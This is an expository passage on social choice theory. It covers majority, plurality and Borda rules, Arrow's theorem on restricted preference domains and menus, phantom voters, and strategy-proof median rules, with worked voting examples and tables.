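### Where each rule works well

Majority rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and independence on any set of rankings. Only decisiveness can fail, so majority rule works well exactly on the cycle-free sets. Besides single-peaked elections, Dasgupta and Maskin cite the French presidential election of 2002. According to polls, nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. If no voter ranks him in the middle, majority rule cannot produce a cycle among the three.

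The Borda rule and plurality produce a winner but violate independence. Suppose 47 of 100 voters rank the candidates abcd, 49 rank them bcad and 4 rank them dabc. Plurality elects b with 49 votes. If d withdraws, its four votes go to a, which wins by 51 to 49. The Borda rule also elects b, by 245 points to 198 for a. If c withdraws instead, a wins by 147 to 145. Majority rule elects a whether or not c and d stand.

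Plurality works well exactly when every triple contains an alternative that no voter ranks first among the three. Under this condition, at most two alternatives on any menu receive votes. Unless they tie, the winner has more than half the votes, and removing a loser cannot reduce the winner's share. If the condition fails, removing a loser can change the winner. For example, if 40% of voters rank a first, 30% rank b first, c second and a third, and 30% rank c first, plurality elects a. If b withdraws, c wins with 60%.

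The Borda rule needs much more agreement. In every triple, one alternative must have the same place within the triple in all admissible rankings, so voters differ only about the order of the other two. Otherwise the set contains rankings such as abc and bca. If three voters hold abc and two hold bca, the Borda rule elects b when c stands and a when c withdraws.

Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024), in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality*, worked out how restrictive these conditions are. With *m* alternatives, the sets that suit plurality can be as large as the single-peaked set, which has 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings, but at most two alternatives can come first in them, because three such alternatives would form a triple in which none is "never first". The sets that suit the Borda rule also have at most two alternatives that come first, and they are far smaller. When *m* is even,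 the largest is built by dividing the alternatives into pairs, fixing the order of the pairs, and letting voters choose only the order within each pair, which gives 2^(*m*/2) rankings.

| Alternatives | Majority | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 45 | 32 | 8 |
| 9 | at least 492 | 256 | 16 |
| 12 | at least 5,520 | 2,048 | 64 |

The table gives the size of the largest set on which each rule works well. Plurality works well only when the contest is effectively between two candidates, and it then elects the majority winner.

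### Why no rule does better than majority

Dasgupta and Maskin's main theorem has two parts. First, if any rule works well on a set of rankings, majority rule does too. Second, suppose majority rule works well on a set, and another rule disagrees with it there at a profile without exceptional ratios. Then there is some set on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

To prove the first part, suppose some rule works well on a set where majority rule does not. The set then contains the orderings abc, bca and cab for some three alternatives. Divide the voters into *n* equal groups, with *n* at least 3 and chosen to avoid the rule's exceptional ratios. By anonymity and neutrality, the result of a contest between two alternatives depends only on the number of groups on each side.

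Suppose that an alternative loses a two-way contest if only one group supports it. Let group 1 rank the alternatives abc, group 2 bca, and all the others cab. If a won among all three, independence would require it to beat c in a two-way contest, but only group 1 prefers a to c. If b won, it would have to beat a, but only group 2 prefers b to a. So c wins, and by independence it must also beat b, although groups 1 and 2 prefer b. An alternative that only two groups support therefore also loses.

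If group 3 also has the ranking bca, the same reasoning shows that an alternative supported by three groups loses. Repeating the argument extends this result to *n* − 1 groups. But then the rival alternative wins with the support of one group, which contradicts the starting assumption. If we assume instead that an alternative supported by one group wins, the same profiles lead to a contradiction in the other direction.

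For the second part, suppose a rule elects b over a although 60% of voters prefer a. Now suppose a third alternative c enters, and 40% of voters rank the three cba, 20% cab and 40% acb. Everyone prefers c to b, so b cannot win. If a won, it would also have to beat b after c withdraws, but we assumed it loses to b. So c wins, and c must also beat a when b withdraws, with 60% support. The rule therefore elects the minority's choice between a and b but the majority's choice between a and c, which violates neutrality. Majority rule works on these rankings because b is never ranked first. Dasgupta and Maskin's full proof also uses a second small set, so that all the profiles compared under neutrality are admissible.

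Majority rule shares this advantage with other rules. For example, a rule that follows the majority when the voters' rankings form a cycle-free set and counts Borda points otherwise works well on exactly the same sets. The theorem therefore supports electing the Condorcet winner when the rankings form a cycle-free set, but it does not help a group choose a rule for the other cases.

All five axioms are necessary. Dasgupta and Maskin list what can match or overtake majority rule when we drop one of them.

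| Axiom dropped | A rule that does as well or better |
|---|---|
| Pareto | electing the alternative that loses every pairwise vote |
| Anonymity | dictatorship |
| Neutrality | a fixed order of precedence that only a unanimous vote can override |
| Independence | Borda or plurality |
| Generic decisiveness | two-thirds majority |

### What the comparison leaves out

The theorem compares rules by inclusion. Majority rule works well on every set on which some other rule works well, so the conclusion does not depend on how we weight the sets. But this comparison does not measure how often a rule fails. A set that contains abc, bca and cab counts against majority rule even if 98% of the voters hold abc, and a set counts against the Borda rule even if withdrawals would almost never change the Borda winner.

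This matters because the rankings in a large electorate seldom all belong to one cycle-free set. Even the French example covers only "nearly everyone". On sets that allow a cycle, no rule works well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. On these sets, majority rule sometimes has no winner, while the Borda rule has a winner that may depend on which losing candidates stand. Someone who wants a winner every time can reasonably consider the Borda rule's failure milder.

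The choice of independence condition matters more, because Dasgupta and Maskin's result holds with Nash's version but not with Arrow's. They acknowledge that independence is the most controversial of their axioms, particularly among supporters of the Borda rule.

Suppose voters may hold only the rankings abc, bca and cab. Every voter who prefers a to b then gives a one point more than b, and every voter who prefers b to a gives b two points more than a. The Borda order of a and b therefore depends only on who prefers which, as Arrow's independence condition requires, and the same is true of the other pairs. If 40% hold abc, 35% hold bca and 25% hold cab, the majorities form a cycle, so majority rule has no winner, but the Borda rule elects b. On this set the Borda rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, Arrow's independence and generic decisiveness.

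Martin Barbie, Clemens Puppe and Attila Tasnádi determined in 2006 which sets have this property for the Borda rule. In these sets, the alternatives form blocks that all voters rank in the same order, and within each block voters hold either rotations of a single order or at most two different orders. Markström and colleagues show that the largest such sets use mostly blocks of three and have about 3^(*m*/3) rankings. With 12 alternatives, that is 81 rankings, compared with 64 under Nash's condition. These sets are still far smaller than the largest cycle-free ones, so majority rule still works on larger sets than the Borda rule, though not on every set where the Borda rule works.

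### Maskin's case for the Borda rule

Maskin has since argued, in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), that Arrow's version of independence is itself too strong. Maskin accepts the usual reason for the condition, which is to prevent spoilers from taking first places from a similar candidate, but the condition also prevents a rule from using information about how strongly voters feel.

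In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank the candidates acb and 55% rank them bac. The Borda rule gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so a wins with 245 points per 100 voters to b's 210. If the 45% rank the candidates abc instead, b wins. No voter has changed their ranking of a against b, so Arrow's condition forbids this change of winner. Maskin replies that c is not a spoiler, because nobody ranks it first. A voter who puts c between a and b also probably sees a larger gap between them than a voter who puts c below both. The gap is larger on average if voters' strengths of preference come from a distribution that treats the candidates alike.

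Maskin therefore weakens the condition so that the social ranking of two alternatives may also depend on whether voters place others between them. The Borda rule satisfies this for every profile, because the point gap between two alternatives on a ballot depends only on how many others lie between them. Maskin proved that the Borda rule is the only social welfare function that satisfies the weaker condition, Arrow's other conditions, the axioms that Kenneth May used in 1952 to characterize majority rule between two alternatives, and a mild consistency condition. Markström and colleagues note that this result, like the 2008 theorem, assumes a continuum of voters.

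Under Nash's condition, it is a defect that a wins this election only because c is on the ballot, since 55% of voters rank b first. Under Maskin's weaker condition, where voters rank c can count as evidence of how strongly the other 45% prefer a to b. But voters can misreport where they rank c, and under the Borda rule they can gain by doing so.

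## Arrow's theorem when preferences or menus are restricted

When voters may hold any ranking, majority rule can fail to produce an ordering, and the Borda rule violates Arrow's independence condition. Arrow's theorem shows that every other rule also violates at least one of his conditions. But the theorem assumes universal domain, so a group that can exclude some rankings may avoid this result. A group that only has to choose from certain menus may also avoid it.

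### Two forms of the theorem

Arrow's theorem for social welfare functions assumes at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, at least two. Under these assumptions, no social welfare function defined at every profile satisfies the Pareto property, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship together. Le Breton and Weymark call a domain Arrow-consistent if some social welfare function satisfies all three conditions on it.

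The theorem also has a form for correspondences that take a profile and a menu and return a non-empty set of winners from the menu. In this form, four conditions conflict:

- Arrow's choice axiom compares menus at a fixed profile. If the menu shrinks and at least one winner is still available, the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain.
- Independence of infeasible alternatives compares profiles for a fixed menu. The winners depend only on how voters rank the alternatives on the menu.
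- The weak Pareto condition excludes an alternative if everyone prefers some other alternative on the menu.
- Non-dictatorship means that there is no voter whose favourites on the menu always include all the winners.

If there are at least three alternatives, no correspondence that covers every profile and every finite menu satisfies all four.

The Borda rule illustrates the conflict. If two voters rank the alternatives abcd and one ranks them cdab, a wins outright. If b then withdraws and the group recalculates the scores without it, a ties with c, which violates Arrow's choice axiom. If the group keeps the original scores, a still wins, but the result depends on how the voters rank b, which is no longer available. Had the rankings been acdb, acdb and cdba, c would have beaten a by 7 points to 6, although each voter would still rank a, c and d in the same order. This violates independence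 of infeasible alternatives.

The theorem for choices follows from the theorem for orderings. Let society rank x at least as high as y if x wins from the menu {x, y}. To see that this relation is transitive, suppose a wins from {a, b} and b wins from {b, c}. If c wins from {a, b, c}, Arrow's choice axiom requires b to win there too, and if b wins there, it requires a to win. Some alternative must win from {a, b, c}, so a does, and the axiom then implies that a wins from {a, c}. For menus of two, independence of infeasible alternatives is the same as Arrow's pairwise condition. The four conditions would therefore produce a social welfare function that Arrow's theorem rules out.

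This argument requires menus of two and three alternatives, which many real decisions never include. Le Breton and Weymark also point out that Arrow's 1951 book states independence in terms of menus but uses the pairwise form in the proof.

### The profiles behind the proof

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive for a over b if society ranks a above b whenever every member does, however the other voters rank them. By the Pareto property, the group of all voters is decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group to a single voter, and every step requires particular rankings to be admissible.

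Suppose society ranks a above b whenever everyone in a group prefers a to b and everyone outside it prefers b to a. Let the group's members hold abc, and let the outsiders put b first. Society ranks a above b by assumption and b above c because everyone does, so it must rank a above c. Since the outsiders may hold either bac or bca, independence makes the group decisive for a over c, whatever the outsiders' views on that pair. A similar profile makes it decisive for c over b. Repeating these two steps with the alternatives in other roles makes the group decisive for all six ordered pairs and uses all six rankings.

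Suppose a decisive group is divided into two parts, one with the ranking abc and the other with cab, while everyone outside the group has bca. The whole group prefers a to b, so society does too. If society ranks c above b, the cab voters have prevailed on that pair against everyone else. Otherwise society ranks b at least as high as c, so it ranks a above c, and the abc voters have prevailed on a and c against everyone else. By the argument above, the part that prevails is decisive for every pair. With finitely many voters, repeated division ends with one person, who is a dictator.

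| Step | Rankings in the group | Rankings outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Power for a over b gives power for a over c | abc | bac, bca |
| Power for a over b gives power for c over b | cab | cba, bca |
| A decisive group contains a smaller one | abc in one part, cab in the other | bca |

The profile in the last row is the majority cycle, with groups in place of single voters.

The rankings acb and cab are not single-peaked on the line a–b–c, so much of this argument cannot be used. Le Breton and Weymark report a result by Lars Ehlers and Ton Storcken on the part that still applies. A group with the power to put a above b also has the power to put a above c, and hence b above c. But it need not be able to put an alternative above one to its left, so different groups can prevail in the two directions.

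### Saturating sets

Arrow's theorem holds on any free triple, because independence lets us ignore the other alternatives. *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous* (Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, 1979) uses this fact to extend the theorem to many restricted domains.

If all voters share a saturating set of admissible preferences, every social welfare function with the Pareto property and independence is dictatorial. A set is saturating if it has at least two non-trivial pairs of alternatives and all its non-trivial pairs are connected. A pair is trivial if a voter can rank it in only one way. Two pairs are connected if a chain of pairs leads from one to the other and each pair in the chain forms a free triple with the next.

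To see why, suppose {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} are both free triples. As in Blau's version of the theorem, they must have the same dictator, because two different dictators could disagree about b and c. Repeating the argument along the chain covers every non-trivial pair. All voters agree on the trivial pairs, so the Pareto property makes society agree with the dictator there too.

A saturating set of rankings can be very small. Suppose there are 20 alternatives, and all voters agree on which three are best and on how to rank the other 17. Voters then have only six admissible rankings, one for each order of the top three. Those three alternatives form a free triple, so Arrow's conditions conflict. By contrast, the largest known cycle-free set for 20 alternatives has 3,155,366 rankings, and majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions on it when the number of voters is odd.

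The domain in the counterexample to Arrow's 1951 theorem, where every voter ranks d first or last, is not saturating. Voters may disagree about a and d, but no free triple contains d, because d never ranks between two other alternatives.

Saturation is sufficient but not necessary for a dictator to exist. Suppose each voter either is indifferent between a and d or ranks a above b and b above d. No free triple contains both a and d, so this set of preferences is not saturating. But {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} are free triples that share the pair {b, c}, so the same person dictates on both. Whenever that person prefers a to d, they also prefer a to b and b to d, so society must rank a above b and b above d, and therefore a above d.

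The voters also need to have the same admissible set. Suppose person 1 always puts d first and person 2 always puts it last, but each may rank a, b and c in any order. Society can follow person 1 on a, b and c and always put d last. This satisfies Arrow's conditions, but only because society sides with person 2 on the pairs involving d, where both people's preferences are fixed. Le Breton and Weymark prove that on a saturating product domain, some individual dictates on every non-trivial pair.

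### Public goods

Suppose a town must choose how much to spend on parks and roads, so each alternative is a pair of amounts. Economists usually assume that people prefer more of either good (monotonicity), that a weighted average of two pairs is at least as good as the worse pair (convexity), and that small changes in the amounts do not cause jumps in preference (continuity).

With two goods, a pair of bundles is trivial if one has at least as much of both goods and more of one. Three bundles form a free triple only if no pair is trivial and the middle bundle lies below the straight line between the other two. For example, (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) form a free triple. If we replace (2, 2) with (3, 3), the triple is no longer free. The mixture (2.5, 2.5) is at least as good as the worse of (1, 4) and (4, 1), and (3, 3) is better still, so (3, 3) can never rank last.

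Free triples connect any two non-trivial pairs. The table shows how they connect the pair (1, 4), (4, 1) to the pair (5, 8), (8, 5) through two extreme bundles.

| Free triple | Pair shared with the next triple |
|---|---|
| (4, 1), (1, 4), (0, 20) | (1, 4), (0, 20) |
| (1, 4), (0, 20), (20, 0) | (0, 20), (20, 0) |
| (0, 20), (20, 0), (8, 5) | (20, 0), (8, 5) |
| (20, 0), (8, 5), (5, 8) | |

Everyone prefers both bundles in the second pair to both in the first, so no one disagrees about how to rank a bundle from one pair against a bundle from the other. The same person is still the dictator over both pairs. Kalai and colleagues proved the impossibility for three or more public goods, and Le Breton and Weymark sketch the proof for two.

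Domains of spatial preferences in two or more dimensions are also saturating. If three proposals lie on a circle around a possible ideal point, moving the ideal point slightly can put them in any order. Majority cycles in two dimensions are therefore one case of a general problem that no other pairwise method can solve without a dictator.

Excluding a few unusual preferences does not remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions. Suppose a questionnaire asks for finitely many comparisons between bundles, and consider all continuous, monotonic preferences that agree with one set of answers. James Redekop proved in 1991 that Arrow's conditions conflict if, whenever one of these preferences is used to answer a further finite questionnaire, some admissible preference fits the answers. The conditions are compatible only if the admissible set is sparse almost everywhere.

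Arrow's conditions can be met on one sparse set of preferences, in which there are two public goods and each voter trades one for the other at a constant rate. When neither of two bundles dominates the other, voters whose rates are above some threshold prefer one bundle, and voters whose rates are below it prefer the other. Society can therefore adopt the preferences of the voter with the median rate. With three or more goods, constant exchange rates again give a saturating set.

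When people divide private goods and care only about their own share, a social welfare function can satisfy Arrow's conditions without producing a best division. Le Breton and Weymark discuss a rule by Kim Border that, with two people, mostly follows person 2's preferences, so moving goods from person 1 to person 2 is an improvement as long as person 1 keeps something. But the rule ranks the division that leaves person 1 with nothing at the bottom, so a fixed stock of goods has no best division. Donald Campbell proved that Arrow's conditions conflict again if the rule must have a best alternative on every closed and bounded menu.

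### When one person's ranking is fixed

The person who designs a voting rule may also be one of the voters, and presumably knows their own ranking. Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, studied domains in which one voter's ranking is fixed and everyone else may hold any ranking. Philosophers have discussed a similar case in choosing between scientific theories, where criteria such as simplicity and accuracy play the role of voters. The ranking by simplicity may be fixed, while the ranking by accuracy depends on the data.

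Arrow's conditions are compatible on these domains. If person 1 always ranks a above b and b above c, society can always put a first and let either person 2 or a majority vote decide between b and c. Putting a first never violates the Pareto property, because person 1 never prefers b or c to a.

With enough alternatives, everyone can have some power. If three people rank five alternatives and person 1's ranking is always abcde, the social ranking can put a first, then b and c in person 2's order, and then d and e in person 3's order. With *n* people, this construction needs at least 2*n* − 1 alternatives.

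But Nguyen also proved that under all such rules, for any three alternatives, either society always agrees with the fixed ranking on at least one pair, or some other person decides the ranking of all three. Nguyen thinks this is hard to justify among ordinary voters but more reasonable for scientific theories. Theories could be sorted into broad classes by simplicity and ranked within each class by accuracy, which would stop complicated theories from winning by fitting noise in the data.

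### Phantom voters

Single-peaked preferences allow a much more even distribution of power. If the number of voters is odd, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. With an even number, ties can make the social ranking intransitive, as when two voters hold bac and two hold cba on the line a–b–c. Adding one imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking makes the social ranking transitive. In this example, society ranks the alternatives bac if the imaginary voter holds abc, and cba if that voter holds cba.

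Hervé Moulin used imaginary voters, called phantoms, to build resolute rules, and Le Breton and Weymark describe the corresponding social welfare functions. For *n* real voters, each function adds *n* − 1 phantoms, whose fixed rankings are single-peaked on the same line as the real voters' rankings, and applies majority rule to all 2*n* − 1 voters. The total is odd, so the majority relation is an ordering. The real voters outnumber the phantoms, so their unanimous preferences prevail. The rule satisfies independence because it compares two alternatives at a time, and it is anonymous because it treats real voters equally.

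The choice of phantoms determines how many real voters it takes to rank a left-hand alternative above a right-hand one, or the reverse. With three real voters and two phantoms who always prefer the alternative further left, one real voter is enough to rank the left-hand alternative higher, but all three are needed to rank the right-hand one higher. Society's top alternative is then the leftmost of the real voters' favourites. If one phantom always prefers the left and the other the right, they cancel out and the result is ordinary majority rule.

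Ehlers and Storcken found all the social welfare functions that satisfy independence and the Pareto property when alternatives form a continuous line and voters may hold any single-peaked preference. Each function assigns a fixed preference to every possible group of voters, so some of these functions give certain voters more power than others.

### Admissible sets that avoid a dictator

Kalai and Muller (1977) characterized the admissible sets that allow a non-dictatorial social welfare function. They assumed that all voters have the same admissible set and that neither voters nor society can be indifferent.

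They began by showing that the number of voters does not affect whether a non-dictatorial rule exists. A non-dictatorial rule for two voters also works for any larger number, because it can ignore the others. Conversely, a rule for four or more voters becomes a rule for one fewer if we make two of them vote identically. If every rule obtained in this way were dictatorial, the original would be too. Going from three voters to two takes a separate argument, which has to deal with cases such as the "minority rule", under which a lone dissenter always wins.

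With two voters, we can describe a rule by listing the ordered pairs (x, y) for which the social ranking puts x above y when voter 1 prefers x and voter 2 prefers y. Transitivity restricts this list. Suppose voters may disagree about x and y and about x and z.

- If xyz and yzx are both admissible, power for x over y implies power for x over z, and power for z over x implies power for y over x.
- If xyz is admissible, power for x over y and for y over z implies power for x over z. Power for z over x implies power for y over x or for z over y.

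For example, suppose voter 1 ranks xyz and voter 2 ranks yzx. If voter 1 can put x above y in society's ranking, society must also put x above z, because both voters prefer y to z. It must do so even though voter 2 prefers z to x. Kalai and Muller call an admissible set decomposable if some list obeys these conditions and gives each voter power over at least one pair on which the voters can disagree. They proved that an admissible set allows a non-dictatorial rule exactly when it is decomposable.

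Single-peaked sets are decomposable, because voter 1's list can contain every pair in which x lies to the left of y. Voter 2 then has the same list, so society ranks the left-hand alternative of each pair above the right-hand one unless both voters prefer the right-hand one. This is majority rule with two real voters and one phantom voter who always prefers the left-hand alternative.

With three alternatives, excluding one ranking is enough to allow a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Suppose voters may hold any ranking except cba. Let society follow voter 2, except that it puts a above c if voter 1 prefers a to c. This exception could create a cycle only if voter 2 held the excluded ranking cba. More generally, the only sets of admissible rankings on three alternatives for which Arrow's other conditions imply a dictator are the full set of six and those with a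 single ranking. If a set has two to five rankings, some missing ranking has a first and last alternative about which voters can disagree, and the same construction works for that pair.

This rule is far from majority rule, because voter 2 decides almost everything. Majority rule works on domains with at most four of the six rankings when the number of voters is odd. Barberà and colleagues note that rules found by slightly changing a domain on which Arrow's theorem holds are mostly unattractive because partial dictators remain. Blair and Muller's *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences* characterizes the product domains on which every voter can have some power. Busetto, Codognato and Tonin (2012) extended the original characterization to rules that allow social ties.

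### Restricting the menus

A group that only needs to make a choice can also restrict the menus, but this does not help much if voters may still hold any preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott proved in 1982 that the four conditions for correspondences conflict even if the group faces only large menus, such as those that leave out at most one alternative.

Arrow's conditions are compatible if one alternative, such as the status quo, is on every menu. In 1987, Allan Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and John Weymark constructed a rule that satisfies them. Each voter gives one point to every alternative they prefer to the status quo and takes one point from every alternative they like less. The alternative with the most points wins. Ties go to the alternative with the fewest opponents, then to voter 1's favourite among those still tied, and so on through the voters. Scores do not change when other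 alternatives leave the menu, so Arrow's choice axiom holds. Each score depends only on comparisons with the status quo, which is always available, so independence of infeasible alternatives also holds.

The tie-break gives some voters priority, and no rule can avoid such inequality if there are at least three other alternatives and every menu containing the status quo is possible. When everyone ranks the status quo last, the Pareto condition excludes the status quo and the group faces Arrow's original problem with the remaining alternatives, so some voter must be a dictator at these profiles.

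### Single-peaked preferences and interval menus

Restricting both preferences and menus works better. Suppose a group must locate a library on a street, everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and the available sites always form an unbroken stretch. Three people's favourite sites are at 2, 5 and 9 kilometres. The group picks the available site nearest the median, 5, so if only sites between 6 and 8 kilometres are available, it picks 6.

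The rule needs no information about unavailable sites. Within this stretch, the three people's best sites are 6, 6 and 8, and their median is also 6. If the stretch shrinks to sites between 6 and 7 kilometres, the rule still chooses 6, as Arrow's choice axiom requires.

In 1984 Moulin studied rules that always choose one site, are anonymous, satisfy the Pareto condition and both of Arrow's conditions on choices, and respond continuously when the ends of the stretch move. He showed that any such rule chooses the available site nearest to the median of the *n* voters' favourites and *n* − 1 fixed phantom favourites. Ehlers later studied the choice of several sites when people care only about their favourite among those chosen. With two sites, one must be the best available site for the person with the leftmost favourite, and the other must be the best for the person with the rightmost. With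 more than two sites, but fewer sites than people, no rule satisfies all the conditions.

### Menus that reveal whole preferences

In two or more dimensions, a different kind of menu makes the conditions compatible. Le Breton and Weymark (2000), in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences*, considered menus with an interior, those that contain a small disc of alternatives, or a small ball in higher dimensions.

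Suppose each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal. Their indifference curves are then circles around the ideal point, and even a short arc of a circle determines its centre. If two voters rank the budgets in a small disc the same way, they therefore have the same ideal point and agree about every other budget. Two different profiles never coincide on a menu with an interior, so every rule trivially satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives on such menus.

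The group can then use a rule that compares total welfare. For example, it can choose the available budgets closest to the average of the voters' ideal points, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances to those points. If the ideal points are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the average is (2, 2), and if total spending may not exceed 3, the group chooses (1.5, 1.5). This rule is anonymous and has the Pareto property. It satisfies Arrow's choice axiom because it uses the same ordering for every menu.

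That ordering violates Arrow's pairwise independence. With the ideal points above, society ranks (2, 0) above (4, 0). If the second voter's ideal point moves to (18, 0), the average moves to (6, 2) and society ranks (4, 0) above (2, 0), although no voter has changed their ranking of these two budgets. A voter's ranking of two points shows only which one is closer to their ideal, while their preferences over a disc determine exactly where the ideal is. The social welfare function version of the theorem requires society to rank each pair from the voters' rankings of that pair alone, so the impossibility still holds for that version.

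The same argument applies to people who always want more of every public good, if their preferences are analytic. The values of an analytic function on any small region determine it everywhere else. Le Breton and Weymark show that these preferences form a saturating set, so they do not allow a non-dictatorial social welfare function. But if all menus are closed, bounded sets with a nonempty interior, some anonymous correspondences satisfy the other conditions.

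This way of avoiding Arrow's conclusion relies on an exact property that no finite number of observed choices could establish. If voters may have any continuous, strictly convex preferences with an ideal point, two profiles can agree on a menu and differ elsewhere. John Duggan proved in 1996 that the four conditions cannot all hold for such preferences if every closed, bounded and convex set can be a menu. These menus include line segments, which have no interior. When Le Breton and Weymark wrote their survey, it was not known whether the conditions still conflict if menus without an interior are excluded.

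Even when independence applies, a rule can satisfy it in a perverse way. David Donaldson and Weymark showed this in 1988 for public goods when every menu contains all sufficiently small bundles. Under their rule, person 1 chooses from the whole menu if preferences over bundles close to zero match a reference profile, and otherwise person 2 does. The rule satisfies all four conditions, but the choice depends on preferences over bundles that nobody would choose. Donaldson and Weymark therefore proposed that preferences over Pareto-dominated alternatives should not matter. With this stronger condition, the impossibility returns if menus need not be convex. If all menus are convex, the conditions are compatible for two public goods, but Duggan proved that they conflict for three or more.

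Exchange economies provide a more natural possibility result. Suppose each menu consists of all ways to divide a stock of private goods, and the group starts with equal shares and lets people trade to a competitive equilibrium. This rule satisfies all four conditions, provided that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Here it is Arrow's choice axiom that never applies, because an efficient division uses up the whole stock and so is not available when the stock is smaller.

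### Manipulation and corruption

Kalai and Muller also connected Arrow's problem to strategic voting. For finitely many alternatives and strict preferences, a set of admissible preferences allows a non-dictatorial social welfare function exactly when it allows a non-dictatorial voting procedure that nobody can manipulate. The procedure must choose one alternative from every menu, never choose one that everyone ranks below another on the menu, and keep its choice when unchosen alternatives are removed from the menu.

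Indifference complicates this link, particularly for private alternatives. When people divide a cake and care only about their own slices, each is indifferent between any two divisions that give them the same slice. Kalai and Ritz (1980), in *Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions*, found the admissible sets that allow non-dictatorial welfare functions for private alternatives. As with public alternatives, whether a set allows such a function does not depend on the number of people.

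Zvi Ritz then added a condition about corruption. A correspondence is corruptible if someone can change the outcome by misreporting their preferences without changing its value to themselves. Such a person gains nothing directly, but could use their report to obtain a bribe or to blackmail others.

Ritz (1981), in *Restricted Domains, Arrow Social Welfare Functions and Noncorruptible and Nonmanipulable Social Choice*, gives an example with three people and three public alternatives. Person 1 always ranks them abc and person 2 always ranks them cba. Person 3 either ranks them abc or is indifferent between b and c and ranks a above or below both. The rule elects a whenever it is available. From {b, c}, it elects c if person 3 reports being indifferent between b and c and ranking a last, and b otherwise. Nobody can gain by lying, but if person 3 is indifferent between b and c, they can decide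 which of the two wins by changing where they rank a, which is not on the menu.

Ritz shows that, for private alternatives, the individuals' admissible sets of preferences allow an Arrow-type social welfare function exactly when they allow a non-dictatorial social choice correspondence that is rational, non-manipulable and non-corruptible. Here "rational" means that the correspondence satisfies Arrow's choice axiom and the Pareto property, and selects several alternatives only if everyone is indifferent among them.

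Ritz (1981) proved a version of Arrow's theorem for decisions that combine public and private parts, such as choosing a cake's flavour and dividing it. The theorem assumes finitely many alternatives. The welfare function must also satisfy positive association, and it must not be the rule that declares a social tie whenever people disagree.

We can turn a correspondence into a social ordering by ranking x above y if only x wins from {x, y}. To check independence, we take two profiles that agree on how each voter ranks x and y, and switch voters from one profile to the other, one at a time. If the winner changed when a voter switched, that voter could manipulate the rule by reporting the preferences that give their favoured result or, if indifferent between x and y, could corrupt it. Since neither is possible, the winner stays the same.

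In the other direction, the correspondence selects society's top alternatives from each menu. It is non-corruptible if independence holds, and also non-manipulable if positive association holds as well. Ritz left open whether some admissible sets allow non-manipulable rules, but only corruptible ones.

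## Strategy-proof rules on restricted domains

The link Kalai and Muller found between Arrow's conditions and manipulation applies to rules that choose from every menu. Many groups face only one menu, such as the list of candidates in an election. Strategy-proofness requires that no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking. This is a severe condition even with a single menu, and its severity depends on which rankings voters may hold.

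### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the central result. A resolute rule is a dictatorship if it is strategy-proof, returns a winner at every profile, and lets each of at least three alternatives win at some profile.

The two-voter case shows how the proof works. An alternative that both voters rank first must win. It wins at some profile, and it keeps winning as each voter in turn moves it to first place, because otherwise that voter could make it win again by reporting their old ranking.

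Suppose voter 1's ranking begins ab and voter 2's begins ba. The winner is a or b, because voter 1 could get b by ranking it first. Say a wins. Then a wins at every profile in which voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. If another ranking with b on top made b win, voter 2 would report it instead. If another ranking with a on top made a lose, voter 1 would report the original ranking instead.

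If voter 2 prevailed with a third alternative c against a, a voter 2 who truly ranks b first and c second would report c first and get c instead of a. So voter 1 prevails with a against c. If voter 2 prevailed with b against c, a voter 1 who truly ranks c first and a second would report a first and get a instead of b. So voter 1 also prevails with c against b. Repeating these steps with the alternatives in other roles proves that voter 1 is a dictator, and a further argument extends the result to more voters.

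This proof relies on universal domain. Each step compares an honest report with a false one, so the rule must choose a winner at both profiles, and with three alternatives the steps use all six rankings. If the alternatives lie on a line in the order a–b–c, no single-peaked ranking has a and c in the top two places. A strategy-proof rule for single-peaked rankings can therefore elect b as a compromise when the voters' favourites are a and c.

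### Moulin's median rules

In 1980, Moulin described the strategy-proof rules for voters whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same fixed line. The anonymous ones take the *n* voters' favourites, or peaks, add *n* − 1 fixed points as the peaks of phantom voters, and elect the median of all 2*n* − 1 points.

For example, three people must agree on the site of a bus stop, and their peaks are at 2, 3 and 9 kilometres along a road. With phantom peaks at 5 and 6, the five points are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, so the stop goes at the median, 5 kilometres.

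The person at 2 would like the stop further left, but reporting any site up to 5 leaves the median at 5, and reporting 8 moves it to 6, which is worse. The person at 9 would like it further right, but reporting any site from 5 upwards leaves the median at 5, and reporting 4 moves it to 4. The same reasoning covers every profile. A voter whose peak wins cannot gain by misreporting. If the winner lies to the right of a voter's peak, a false peak to the left of the winner changes nothing, and one to the right can only push the winner further away.

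The positions of the phantoms determine how the group compromises. With phantoms at 5 and 6, the stop is between 5 and 6 unless all three peaks are below 5 or all three are above 6, in which case it is at the real peak nearest the phantoms. If the number of voters is odd and half the phantoms are at each end of the line, they cancel out and the rule selects the Condorcet winner.

Some strategy-proof rules give voters unequal power. According to Barberà and colleagues, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity assigns a point to each group of voters. For each group, the rule finds the rightmost position among the group's point and its members' peaks. The winner is the leftmost of these positions. With phantoms at 5 and 6, every single voter has the point 6 and every pair has the point 5, so any two voters with peaks below 5 can keep the stop from going beyond 5. A dictatorship of voter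 1 assigns the left end to every group that contains voter 1 and the right end to every other group.

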